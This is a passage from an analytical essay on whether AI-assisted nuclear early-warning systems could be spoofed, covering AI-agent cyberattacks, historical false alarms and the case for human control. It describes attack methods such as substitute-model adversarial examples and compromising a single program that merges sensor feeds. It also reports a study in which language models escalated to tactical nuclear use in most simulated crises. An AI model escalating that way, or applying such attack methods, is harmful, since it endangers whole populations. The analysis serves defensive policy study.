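Tamburrini wrote in 2023 that hacking still depended on skilled manual work. People had to find a flaw, build a tool to exploit it, and explore the target's network, which limited the speed and scale of attacks. That limit has since weakened considerably. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations at once. AI agents carried out about 80–90% of the operation. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found automated attack capabilities in tests of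 two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

An adversary trying to deceive a warning system would find AI agents most useful for searching the system's suppliers, contractors and maintenance firms for a weak point. The agents could search many of these firms at once, which used to take a large staff. They would still have to get from a supplier's office network into a classified one. No public evidence shows that AI agents have broken into a nuclear warning network.

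A different concern arose on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have existed as long as the algorithms have. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

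*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run the country's most sensitive networks, including classified and military ones, to "immediately accelerate" the switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. On that day too, the NSA and two other government bodies said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

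Some of the coverage conflated the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December with a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards, which Anthropic had described in papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to those papers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced are unrelated to the papers.

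Nothing published ties these weaknesses to nuclear systems. Raw Story's *NSA 'red alert' sets off mass freakout over 'nuclear secrets' threat* (2026) shows that people were worried about a connection, but public alarm is not evidence that one exists. The NSA's advice covers military command systems in general, so it presumably applies to nuclear command too, but that doesn't show that the flawed algorithms protect any nuclear link.

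Weak cryptography could matter to spoofing because computers use digital signatures to check that a message or software update came from the right sender. An attacker who could forge a signature might pass off false sensor data or a tampered update as genuine, but would still need a way to deliver it to the right machine. If a flaw does turn out to affect a military system, old equipment is the main worry because operators may be unable to replace its cryptography quickly. According to Otto, the NSA told operators to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch.

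### Obstacles for the attacker

An adversary's first obstacle is network isolation. Most hackers cannot reach a computer that has no connection to the internet, and Johnson and Krabill found that Russian analysts tend to regard their country's nuclear network as fairly safe for this reason. But isolation is seldom complete, because software updates, spare parts and maintenance staff all have to come in from outside. Machine learning adds to this traffic because engineers keep retraining and replacing the models.

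Old hardware also protects a system because few outsiders understand it, it may have no spare capacity for an intruder's program, and much of it cannot run a modern AI model that an attacker could fool. Each upgrade reduces this protection, so Tamburrini, drawing on the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, recommends that militaries limit the new functions they seek.

Keeping the model classified makes it harder to design an adversarial example, since the attacker cannot easily calculate which changes would fool an unknown model. The attacker could train a substitute and hope that both models make the same mistakes, which sometimes happens. A rival state would also have better data on its own missiles than the United States has. But it could not easily rehearse the deception, because the results would appear only on the defender's screens. The first full test might have to be the attack itself.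 Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the defender. Hays argues that proprietary software and excessive secrecy hinder the independent checks that could reveal a flaw.

Using several kinds of sensor is probably the best protection. A forger would have to produce a heat signal and matching radar tracks, with the right timing and path, at sites thousands of kilometres apart. If, for example, the chance of deceiving each type of sensor is one in 100 and the two are independent, the chance of deceiving both is one in 10,000. But if both feeds pass through one program before anyone sees them, an attacker could falsify both by taking control of that program. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the feeds separate until a person has compared them, as the rule of dual phenomenology is meant to ensure. Hays warns that automation designed for speed could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first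 signal.

Radar also limits how long a false satellite warning can remain credible. If the radars find nothing where the satellites reported an attack, the crews have good reason to doubt the warning. An attacker who deceived only the satellites would have about ten minutes before radar data were due, though the president could already be on the phone by then.

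## Could a false warning lead to nuclear escalation, and who would want one?

No publicly known nuclear alarm has come from an enemy's spoofing. Warning systems have often reported attacks that weren't happening, but the known causes include test data, a failed computer chip, sunlight reflecting off clouds and a research rocket. These accidents are still useful evidence of what a forged warning might do, because the crews didn't know at first that the alarms were false.

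### False alarms since 1979

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and silo missiles. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the pattern was unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false warning to software for testing NORAD's computers, which somehow got into the live display, rather than to the training tape that people usually blame. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

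NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could see this because some sensors sent data straight to their command posts as well as to NORAD. They noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds, and an emergency conference judged the warning false in under six minutes, according to a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file. By then ten fighters had taken off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him on board.

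The Archive also quotes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979, but he may have combined two false alarms, because the hour and the number would better fit a fault the following June, which began at 2:26 a.m. and made the digit 2 appear across the displays.

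In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate on their investigation of the false warning of 3 June 1980. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon received indications of a different attack. A chip had failed in the device that composed NORAD's messages to the other command posts. These messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

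Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

In two other cases, the sensors detected real objects. In October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning and describes wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes" in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and one missile's projected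 path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A declassified memo in the National Security Archive records that the conference ended five minutes later, when crews determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came in September 1983. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts how the satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, did not report an attack because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and unproven. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov later recalled that about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure it was false.

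Many of Petrov's superiors might have found the warning believable. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983, senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike to varying degrees.

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising from Norway on a path like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Russian officers established within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Analysts still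 disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

Sensor data exposed the false warnings caused by computer faults, and a few more minutes of tracking resolved those in which a sensor had detected something real. The reported attacks in 1980 and 1983 were also implausible, because the first showed random numbers of missiles and the second showed only five. A forger who knew this history would avoid both mistakes. The 1979 test data are the closest thing on record to a good forgery, because they looked realistic and could be exposed only by checking the sensor data through a separate route.

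People who studied the American alarms disagreed about how serious they were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 incidents had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. Five years later, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views are compatible if GAO meant the bombers and command aircraft, which did react, while the senators meant a launch.

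The senators' figures support their view. Between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD called 147 conferences about detections that might threaten North America. Only four alarms went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none reached the final level, which brings in the president. But as the Archive notes, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious dispute with Moscow. An adversary could deliberately time a false warning to coincide with a crisis, which an accidental error would do only by chance.

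### Systems that states have deceived

States have deceived other kinds of system. Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Acton (2020) notes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that it also made the monitoring equipment display falsely reassuring readings, so that operators wouldn't discover why the machines were failing. Acton also cites an *Aviation Week & Space Technology* report that Israel used an electronic attack to blind Syrian air defences in 2007 while its aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Israel has not explained how its aircraft got through.

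Both operations were meant to hide something real. In the early 1960s, a CIA programme called Palladium instead created false returns on Soviet-made radars in Cuba to see how they responded, according to The War Zone's *CIA's Predecessor to the SR-71 Blackbird Tested Electron Guns*. So one nuclear-armed state made its rival's radars show false targets in one of the tensest places of the Cold War. But these were air-defence radars, and the CIA wanted to learn how well they worked, not to start a fight.

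A broken communications link can also cause alarm. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the fault to a badly seated circuit card and found no sign of sabotage. The same fault would be more alarming in a crisis. Acton suggests that operators may be tempted to blame a malfunction on a cyberattack, especially if they would otherwise be blamed for it.

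### Why a rival would rather hide an attack than fake one

A nuclear-armed state that convinced its enemy that missiles were coming would risk retaliation for a strike it never launched. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that many possible disasters never happen because nobody expects to benefit from causing them. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, gives two reasons for breaking into a rival's nuclear command system, neither of which requires a fake attack. A state might do it to gather intelligence in peacetime, or to support counterforce in wartime, which means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

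An attacker planning a counterforce strike has a reason to blind the enemy's warning system. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, an American programme known from papers that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a NATO source. Decades before today's deepfakes, the papers proposed blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated commanders' voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines.

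Blinding an enemy makes little sense without a real strike to follow. As Gartzke and Lindsay explain, the enemy would eventually see again, assume an attack was coming and hurry to restore its ability to launch. The blinding would also reveal the method, so the attacker could probably use it only once. Acton thinks an attacker could hope for a "pause button" at best. He doubts that a cyberattack could shut down a nuclear command system permanently, because states have several systems and could find non-electronic ways to send orders.

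A state might therefore plausibly want to blind an adversary's warning sensors, but only if it has already decided to strike or wants the option ready. Blinding would suppress real warnings rather than create false ones. But if the victim noticed that its sensors had stopped working, it might conclude that missiles were about to follow and react much as it would to a false alarm.

### Secret advantages and bluffs

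Gartzke and Lindsay think a successful intrusion would be most dangerous if the victim never noticed it. Nuclear deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do. A state can reveal that it has hundreds of missiles without making them much less useful, since the enemy could not stop them all. But a cyberattack works only while it is secret. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but after it was discovered, engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks.

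Suppose one state has found a way to stop its rival's missiles from receiving orders. If it announces this, the rival will fix the flaw. If it keeps quiet, it will enter the next crisis confident that it need not back down. The rival will be just as confident because it believes its missiles work, so the two sides will disagree about who would win, and neither will be able to correct the other.

The outcome depends on whether the attacker has really got in, and on what the target detects. Gartzke and Lindsay also allow for a target that wrongly believes that someone has broken in:

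| In a nuclear crisis | No one has compromised the command system | An attacker has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| The target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| The target believes there is an intrusion and that it cannot fix it | A bluff may work, or the target may feel it must use its weapons or lose them | The attacker may win concessions, or the target may feel it must use its weapons or lose them |
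| The target believes it has found and fixed an intrusion | Distrust makes the crisis worse | Distrust makes the crisis worse |

One rational motive for planting false signals is to bluff. A rival might forge signs of an intrusion so that its enemy would doubt its own weapons and make concessions. Unlike a faked missile attack, this bluff is meant to make the enemy feel weak, not to convince it that war has begun. But the rival could not be sure that its enemy would concede, and Gartzke and Lindsay warn that a leader who hated losing might fire first instead.

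Their model assumes fairly rational leaders, and that a target can usually repair an intrusion it has found, which they admit isn't always realistic. They think the danger depends on which states are involved. Two states with strong cyber defences might deter each other from attempting an intrusion. They consider a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous pairing, because the strong state would be tempted to break in and the weak one might not notice. They describe the extra risk of nuclear war as slight, but argue that even a slight increase matters when the harm would be so great.

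### Destroying trust in the warning system

A rival might also want its enemy to stop trusting alarms. After repeated false warnings, crews could learn to wait, which would help an attacker who later launched a real strike.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that this could work to some extent. NORAD sent up fighters in November 1979 but not the following June, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that it had learned something. Before June, Strategic Air Command had told duty officers to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Afterward, it required them under most conditions to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. The change was sensible, but it slowed the response to a first signal. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack preceded by stray and erroneous data.

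An attacker who tried this would have to raise one false alarm after another and trust that none set off a response. Each alarm would give the defender's engineers another chance to find out how the attacker got in. The engineers would probably add checks as well, as NORAD did when it installed a display of the messages it was sending to other command posts.

Distrust could also work against the attacker. Acton argues that a state that doubts it could detect a cyberattack may reasonably think it is under attack even when there is no sign of one. If its radars detected nothing, for example, it might assume that someone had blinded them rather than that nothing was happening.

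### War between two states, started by a third

In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately sets off a war between two states. During the Cold War, some American strategists worried that China might secretly fire a missile from a submarine at the United States or the Soviet Union so that the superpowers would blame each other and fight. Acton calls this fear "clearly absurd" because even a bystander would suffer terribly from such a war. That argument should apply to any government that expects to survive, but it is weaker for a militant group that wants a war.

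In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that AI makes it easier for such a group to try. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a third party fills social media with false satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The rival state cannot tell whether the images are genuine, its generals press it to act, and it strikes first. In another, a group attacks two states at once and makes each believe the other is responsible.

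A militant may already have tried something similar by telephone. On 28 November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened him. Reuters, citing the newspaper *Dawn*, reported that the Pakistani air force spent the next 24 hours on its highest alert. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reports that Pakistan insisted the call had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, while India called it a hoax. A year later, investigators told *Dawn* that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani jail who wanted to raise tensions between the two countries (*Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*).

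The caller had no access to a radar or a military network. The threat was believable because it came while gunmen were killing people in Mumbai, when Pakistan had reason to expect an Indian response. But officials had time to check. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, rang the real Indian minister in the middle of the night to ask about the call. The impostor had tried to reach Rice too, but American officials' checks stopped the call from going through.

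Fabricated news has also drawn a nuclear threat. In 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version of Johnson's argument, describes the episode. Neither country appears to have moved forces in response.

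QOSHE's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) describes a more recent forgery, a 2023 deepfake that led people to believe Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full-scale mobilisation.

In both Pakistani cases, the deception provided false context but no false missile track. Johnson accepts that an attack on warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, although AI may make such attacks easier. The groups with the clearest motive to start a war therefore tend to be unable to carry out such an attack, and the states that could do so have little reason to. A third party seems more likely to start a conventional clash between two nuclear-armed states than to cause an immediate nuclear launch, though in South Asia even a conventional clash would be dangerous.

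### Spying that looks like an attack

Someone could also cause a false alarm by accident. States have a strong peacetime motive to spy on each other's nuclear command systems, if only to see whether the other side is preparing to use its weapons. An intruder who is only collecting information may look the same as one preparing to disable the network. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) calls such preparation by its military name, operational preparation of the environment, and notes that most cyberattacks need it to succeed. A state that found an intruder during a crisis might mistake spying for this preparation and strike first.

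Acton explains that the question would be hard to settle quickly because analysts need time to work out what a piece of malicious software does, and leaders in a crisis may have to decide before the analysts finish. Even if the software could only copy data, the intruder could use the same security hole to install destructive software. A spy satellite seldom causes this problem, because it cannot damage what it photographs.

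Identifying the intruder can be just as hard. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton notes that China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to try to get into American nuclear systems. If Washington found an intruder during a confrontation with one of them, it might blame the wrong state, which would be a catalytic crisis that nobody had planned.

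Spying mistaken for an attack seems the most likely of these explanations for a false alarm. It doesn't require anyone to want a war or fake a missile attack, and governments always have reasons to spy. AI may cause more such scares, because network defence tools that detect more intrusions will also give leaders more of them to interpret.

Discovering an intruder would not necessarily lead to escalation. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that a government might become more willing to compromise if it learned that its command system was vulnerable. There is little evidence to settle the matter. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 wargaming study, notes that researchers largely agree that cyber operations create dangerous incentives for nuclear use, but do not yet know whether some routes to nuclear use are more likely than others.

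Acton recommends that only a head of government should be able to approve a cyber operation against another state's nuclear systems, and that planners should have to offer at least one option that avoided those systems. This would not prevent spying, but someone responsible for the consequences would have to weigh the value of the intelligence against the risk of discovery.

### Escalation without a launch

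A false warning could do serious harm even if no leader came close to ordering a nuclear strike. Its most immediate effect is a higher state of alert. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the procedure was already under way, even though NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The other side may see such movements and respond. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and start their own, in a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out and hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the American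 alert at the time or only read about it in the newspapers.

A state that feared for its missiles might also disperse them by moving mobile launchers out of their bases. This makes the missiles harder to destroy, so it can be purely defensive, but a state would also do it before attacking. Acton lists dispersal, along with nuclear threats, as a step that makes later nuclear use more likely, even when the state doesn't expect to lose its whole force.

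Fear of deception could also lead a state to loosen its own controls. Acton gives the example of a government removing the electronic locks on its weapons because it worries that hackers could use them to block a legitimate order. A government could also turn to pre-delegation, giving subordinates advance authority to launch if they cannot reach the leadership. An officer with that authority might mistake a local communications failure for an attack. These measures would make it harder for a hacker to prevent a launch, but easier for one to cause it.

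Nuclear weapons induce caution, but leaders may be readier to act on a doubtful warning when the response is conventional. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, makes this point about cyber operations. A government that would never launch a nuclear missile because of one strange radar track might still bomb an airfield because of a false report that the enemy was mobilising.

Such strikes could bring nuclear forces into a conventional war because nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share equipment, which Acton (2019) calls entanglement in *For Better or for Worse*. The United States uses some of the same satellites and communication links for nuclear and conventional operations, and Russia and China probably do too. All three countries' war plans include attacks on the systems that help an enemy fight a conventional war. A state that destroyed a radar to protect its aircraft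 could unintentionally remove part of its enemy's nuclear warning system.

The victim would not know why the radar had been hit, a problem Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". If Russia interfered with American early-warning satellites to get its conventional missiles past American defences, Washington might think a nuclear strike was coming. The 2018 American nuclear policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks an adversary might dismiss it as bluster.

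He expects new weapons to make entanglement worse. Hypersonic gliders can carry conventional warheads over long distances while mostly avoiding detection by missile-warning radars, so satellites are the best existing way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed such weapons, Russian and possibly Chinese warning satellites would gain a role in conventional war, and American commanders would have a new reason to attack them. China also appears to be moving towards launch on warning, which adds to the danger because it would then have more to fear from losing its early warning.

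In an entangled system, even a deception about a conventional attack can have nuclear consequences. Suppose a forged video and false network data convince one government that its neighbour is about to invade. It bombs the neighbour's radars and command posts, some of which also serve the neighbour's nuclear forces. The neighbour then disperses its mobile missiles, which the first government takes as proof that the warning was right. A false report of incoming missiles is exposed within about half an hour, when nothing lands, but in this case the bombing and the dispersal would already have happened by the time anyone exposed the forged video.

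## Does the risk of spoofing justify keeping humans in control?

People who want humans to control nuclear use often mention hacking or false data among their reasons, but they seldom explain how the danger leads to the conclusion. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An adversary can feed false data to an AI-assisted warning system, or break into it.
2. The system may then report an attack that isn't happening, as confidently as it would report a real one.
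3. Engineers cannot fully remove this weakness, and no test can show that they have.
4. A person who must approve the next step will stop some of the false warnings that software alone would act on.
5. Stopping them is worth the cost, which includes lost time and some real warnings that the person wrongly rejects.
6. Therefore, a person should have to approve the next step.

Known attacks on machine learning support the first three premises fairly well, although no public evidence shows that anyone has deceived a nuclear warning system. Premise 4 is about people and raises most of the difficulties. The "next step" is also vague, since it could mean interpreting sensor data, confirming a warning, deciding on nuclear use or carrying out the order. An argument that works for one of these jobs may fail for another.

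### Who makes the argument

Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* comes close to making the whole argument. He expects AI to make spoofing, data poisoning and deepfakes harder for early-warning systems to detect in time. He also thinks competition may push militaries to field AI before testing it properly, which would make it easier to subvert. He concludes that without human judgement and supervision, fast but brittle warning software would probably raise more false alarms. But he warns that cyberattacks on AI-controlled systems could cause escalation "even if humans are kept 'in the loop'", which casts doubt on premise 4.

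Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations draws a stronger conclusion in the *Foreign Affairs* article on deepfakes carried by QOSHE. Dumbacher argues that until engineers can prevent hallucinations and spoofing, the US government must ensure that humans control early warning as well as the launch decision. This argument would lapse if engineers solved those problems. Dumbacher also uses "spoofing" loosely, to cover language models that predict inaccurate patterns or facts. That would include mistakes no enemy had caused, so part of the case for human control rests on the risk of ordinary error.

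American officers describe the threat in similar terms but don't usually offer it as a reason for human control. Cotton (2024) said in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that there must always be "a human decision in the loop". Elsewhere in the speech he called for strong cybersecurity to protect nuclear command from "adversary attacks or manipulation", but he did not connect the two points.

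Admiral Richard Correll, his successor at Strategic Command, put cyber at the top of a list of five threats in his first public address as commander, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Top of "Threat Vector" List For STRATCOM Commander*. In August 2026 he warned that adversaries could use AI to produce convincing disinformation and would try to "delay or distort our decision-making", according to Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026). The remedies in that report are to guard networks, work through jamming and protect the integrity of data. In Pentagon testimony to Congress about military AI in general, Sutton (2026) similarly said that AI models are vulnerable at every point in their supply chains, and asked for several layers of security.

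The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the closest thing to an official version of this argument. It expresses concern that "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" could make AI produce misleading outputs, leading to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems.

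The resolution lists hostile interference alongside ordinary malfunction and does not explain how human oversight would deal with either. The draft passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France had already endorsed human control, so opposing the resolution did not amount to rejecting that principle.

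### Reasons that need no enemy

Several other reasons for human control would hold even if no enemy could deceive a warning system. Sensors and software fail on their own, as the false alarms since 1979 show. Someone should answer for a decision that could kill millions, and nobody can hold a program to account. Shanahan adds that people bring moral judgement, common sense and an understanding of context, which he believes machines cannot replicate.

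Language models may also escalate too readily. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4. None ever chose a concession, even when losing.

These reasons support giving humans different jobs. Accountability requires a person to make the decision, but it doesn't require anyone to study radar tracks. A language model's readiness to escalate is a reason not to let it choose or recommend a response, but it matters little to whether other software should be allowed to classify a heat signal. Ordinary error is a reason to have somebody check the warning, and the risk of spoofing at first seems to be the same reason.

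Other safeguards work better against accidents than against spoofing. Accidents happen more or less at random, so engineers can estimate how often a sensor will fail and add a second sensor to catch the failures. But an adversary can study the safeguards, try to defeat them all at once, and choose when to attack.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on any given occasion, the chance that a nuclear attack is under way is one in a million. Two sensors of different kinds monitor for attacks. Each detects 99% of attacks, and each raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. Their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

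A billion such occasions would include 1,000 attacks. A single sensor would detect 990 of them but also raise about a million false alarms, so the chance of an attack given its alarm alone would be only about 0.1%. Two sensors would both detect about 980 of the attacks, and both would raise a false alarm at the same time only about 1,000 times. When both alarms sound, the chance of an attack is therefore 980 in 1,980, or about 50%.

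If an enemy also spoofs both sensors on one occasion in 100,000, there are 10,000 more false double alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to 980 in 11,980, or about 8%. Better sensors would hardly help. Even if they never missed an attack or raised an alarm by accident, there would be 1,000 real double alarms and 10,000 spoofed ones, so only about 9% would be real.

Suppose next that a person must confirm every double alarm, and passes 90% of the true ones but only 10% of the false ones, whether the false ones were caused by an accident or an enemy. About 882 true alarms and 1,100 false ones get through, so a confirmed warning has about a 45% chance of being real, up from 8%. However careful the procedure looked, the figure would stay at 8% if the person passed true and false alarms at the same rate.

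But this person also rejects 98 of the 980 real warnings. Johnson writes that Chinese planners have given priority to avoiding missed attacks, while Americans generally worry more about false alarms. The two might therefore disagree about whether such a person was worth having. A state whose forces could survive a first strike can better tolerate a missed warning.

In a crisis, an attack is more likely even before any alarm. If the chance is one in 1,000 and the enemy spoofs no more often than on a quiet day, a double alarm means about a 99% chance of attack. The person's opinion also counts for less, because rejecting the double alarm would still leave about a 91% chance of attack. On a quiet day, rejecting it would reduce the chance from 8% to about 1%.

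However, an adversary who wanted to start a war or provoke a mistake would have more reason to try spoofing in a crisis. If spoofing also became 1,000 times more likely, rising to one occasion in 100, the chance of an attack after a double alarm would again be only about 9%.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 0.1% |
| Both raise an alarm, and nobody is spoofing | 50% |
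| Both raise an alarm, and an enemy spoofs them on 1 occasion in 100,000 | 8% |
| The same, confirmed by a person who stops 90% of all false alarms | 45% |
| The same, confirmed by a person who passes true and false alarms equally | 8% |
| A crisis, with spoofing no likelier than before | 99% |
| A crisis, with spoofing on 1 occasion in 100 | 9% |

If *p* is the chance of an attack and *s* is the chance of a spoof, both small, the odds that a double alarm is real are approximately 0.98*p* / (0.000001 + *s*), where 0.000001 is the chance that both sensors fail together by accident. When *s* is much larger than 0.000001, the odds are close to *p*/*s*, and the quality of the sensors barely affects them.

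Nobody has a reliable figure for *p* or *s*. A program that reports a 99% chance of attack has some value of *s* built into it, even if its designers never thought about it and in effect set it to zero. A president who knew this would have reason to distrust a precise number, especially during a crisis. Even if the 99% estimate were sound, there would be no attack in about one of every 100 such cases, and a launch then would begin a nuclear war by mistake.

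### A person at the same screen

It isn't obvious how the person in the example stops nine spoofs out of ten. If the person relies on the same data as the program, their check isn't independent, and a forgery good enough to deceive the program may well deceive them too. Johnson describes an attacker who manipulates data without either the AI or its human operator noticing.

Suppose the person in the example still stops 90% of accidental false alarms but cannot tell a spoof from a real attack, and so passes 90% of both. About 882 real warnings get through, along with 100 accidental alarms and 9,000 spoofs. A confirmed warning then has about a 9% chance of being real, barely above the 8% chance if no one checked. A crew with an excellent record of catching faults could be almost useless against a spoof, and no one could tell this from its record.

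AI can make an independent check harder even when nobody has tampered with the display. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) points out that Stanislav Petrov could dismiss the Soviet alarm of 1983 because he understood how the satellites worked and knew they might fail. It contrasts him with an official who receives a model's estimate that a launch is 94% probable and cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it. That official could reject the estimate on a hunch, but would have trouble explaining why to a superior with a few minutes to decide.

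People also tend to accept automated advice, even when they are responsible for the final check. Johnson's review of the research reports that people are slow to trust such advice, but come to trust it as it proves reliable, and may then follow it even when the evidence contradicts it. People can also put in less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they do when they share it with colleagues. US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to the 2003 incidents in which Patriot missile crews shot at friendly aircraft. Training people about the bias reduced some kinds of error, but these studies did not test crews facing a nuclear warning.

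An adversary can also deceive people without attacking the warning system. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites Herbert Lin's view that AI could raise nuclear risks by amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts, leaving less time for decisions, and exploiting the weaknesses of people and institutions in nuclear command. Dumbacher worries that policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices more than an intelligence assessment.

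Forgers already choose messages that would matter to a nuclear decision. Johnson reports that in 2017 counterintelligence officials in South Korea dealt with fake phone and social media alerts that ordered American defence personnel to leave the peninsula. Nazir and Imtiaz describe AI-generated audio that circulated in May 2025, hours after Indian strikes on Pakistan, in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields spread alongside it. Neither episode led to nuclear use, and neither shows that a leader believed the forgery.

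Direct deception creates a problem for premise 4 that better displays would not solve. A human check removes some of the errors that software would make, but it also gives the attacker another target. For example, a forged recording could convince a leader that an enemy is about to strike, even though the sensors and software correctly report that nothing is happening. Removing people would not reliably prevent this kind of error, because software that reads news and intelligence reports could also treat the recording as genuine. But for the risk of spoofing to justify human control, human control has to remove more of that risk than it adds.

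### Outside context and time

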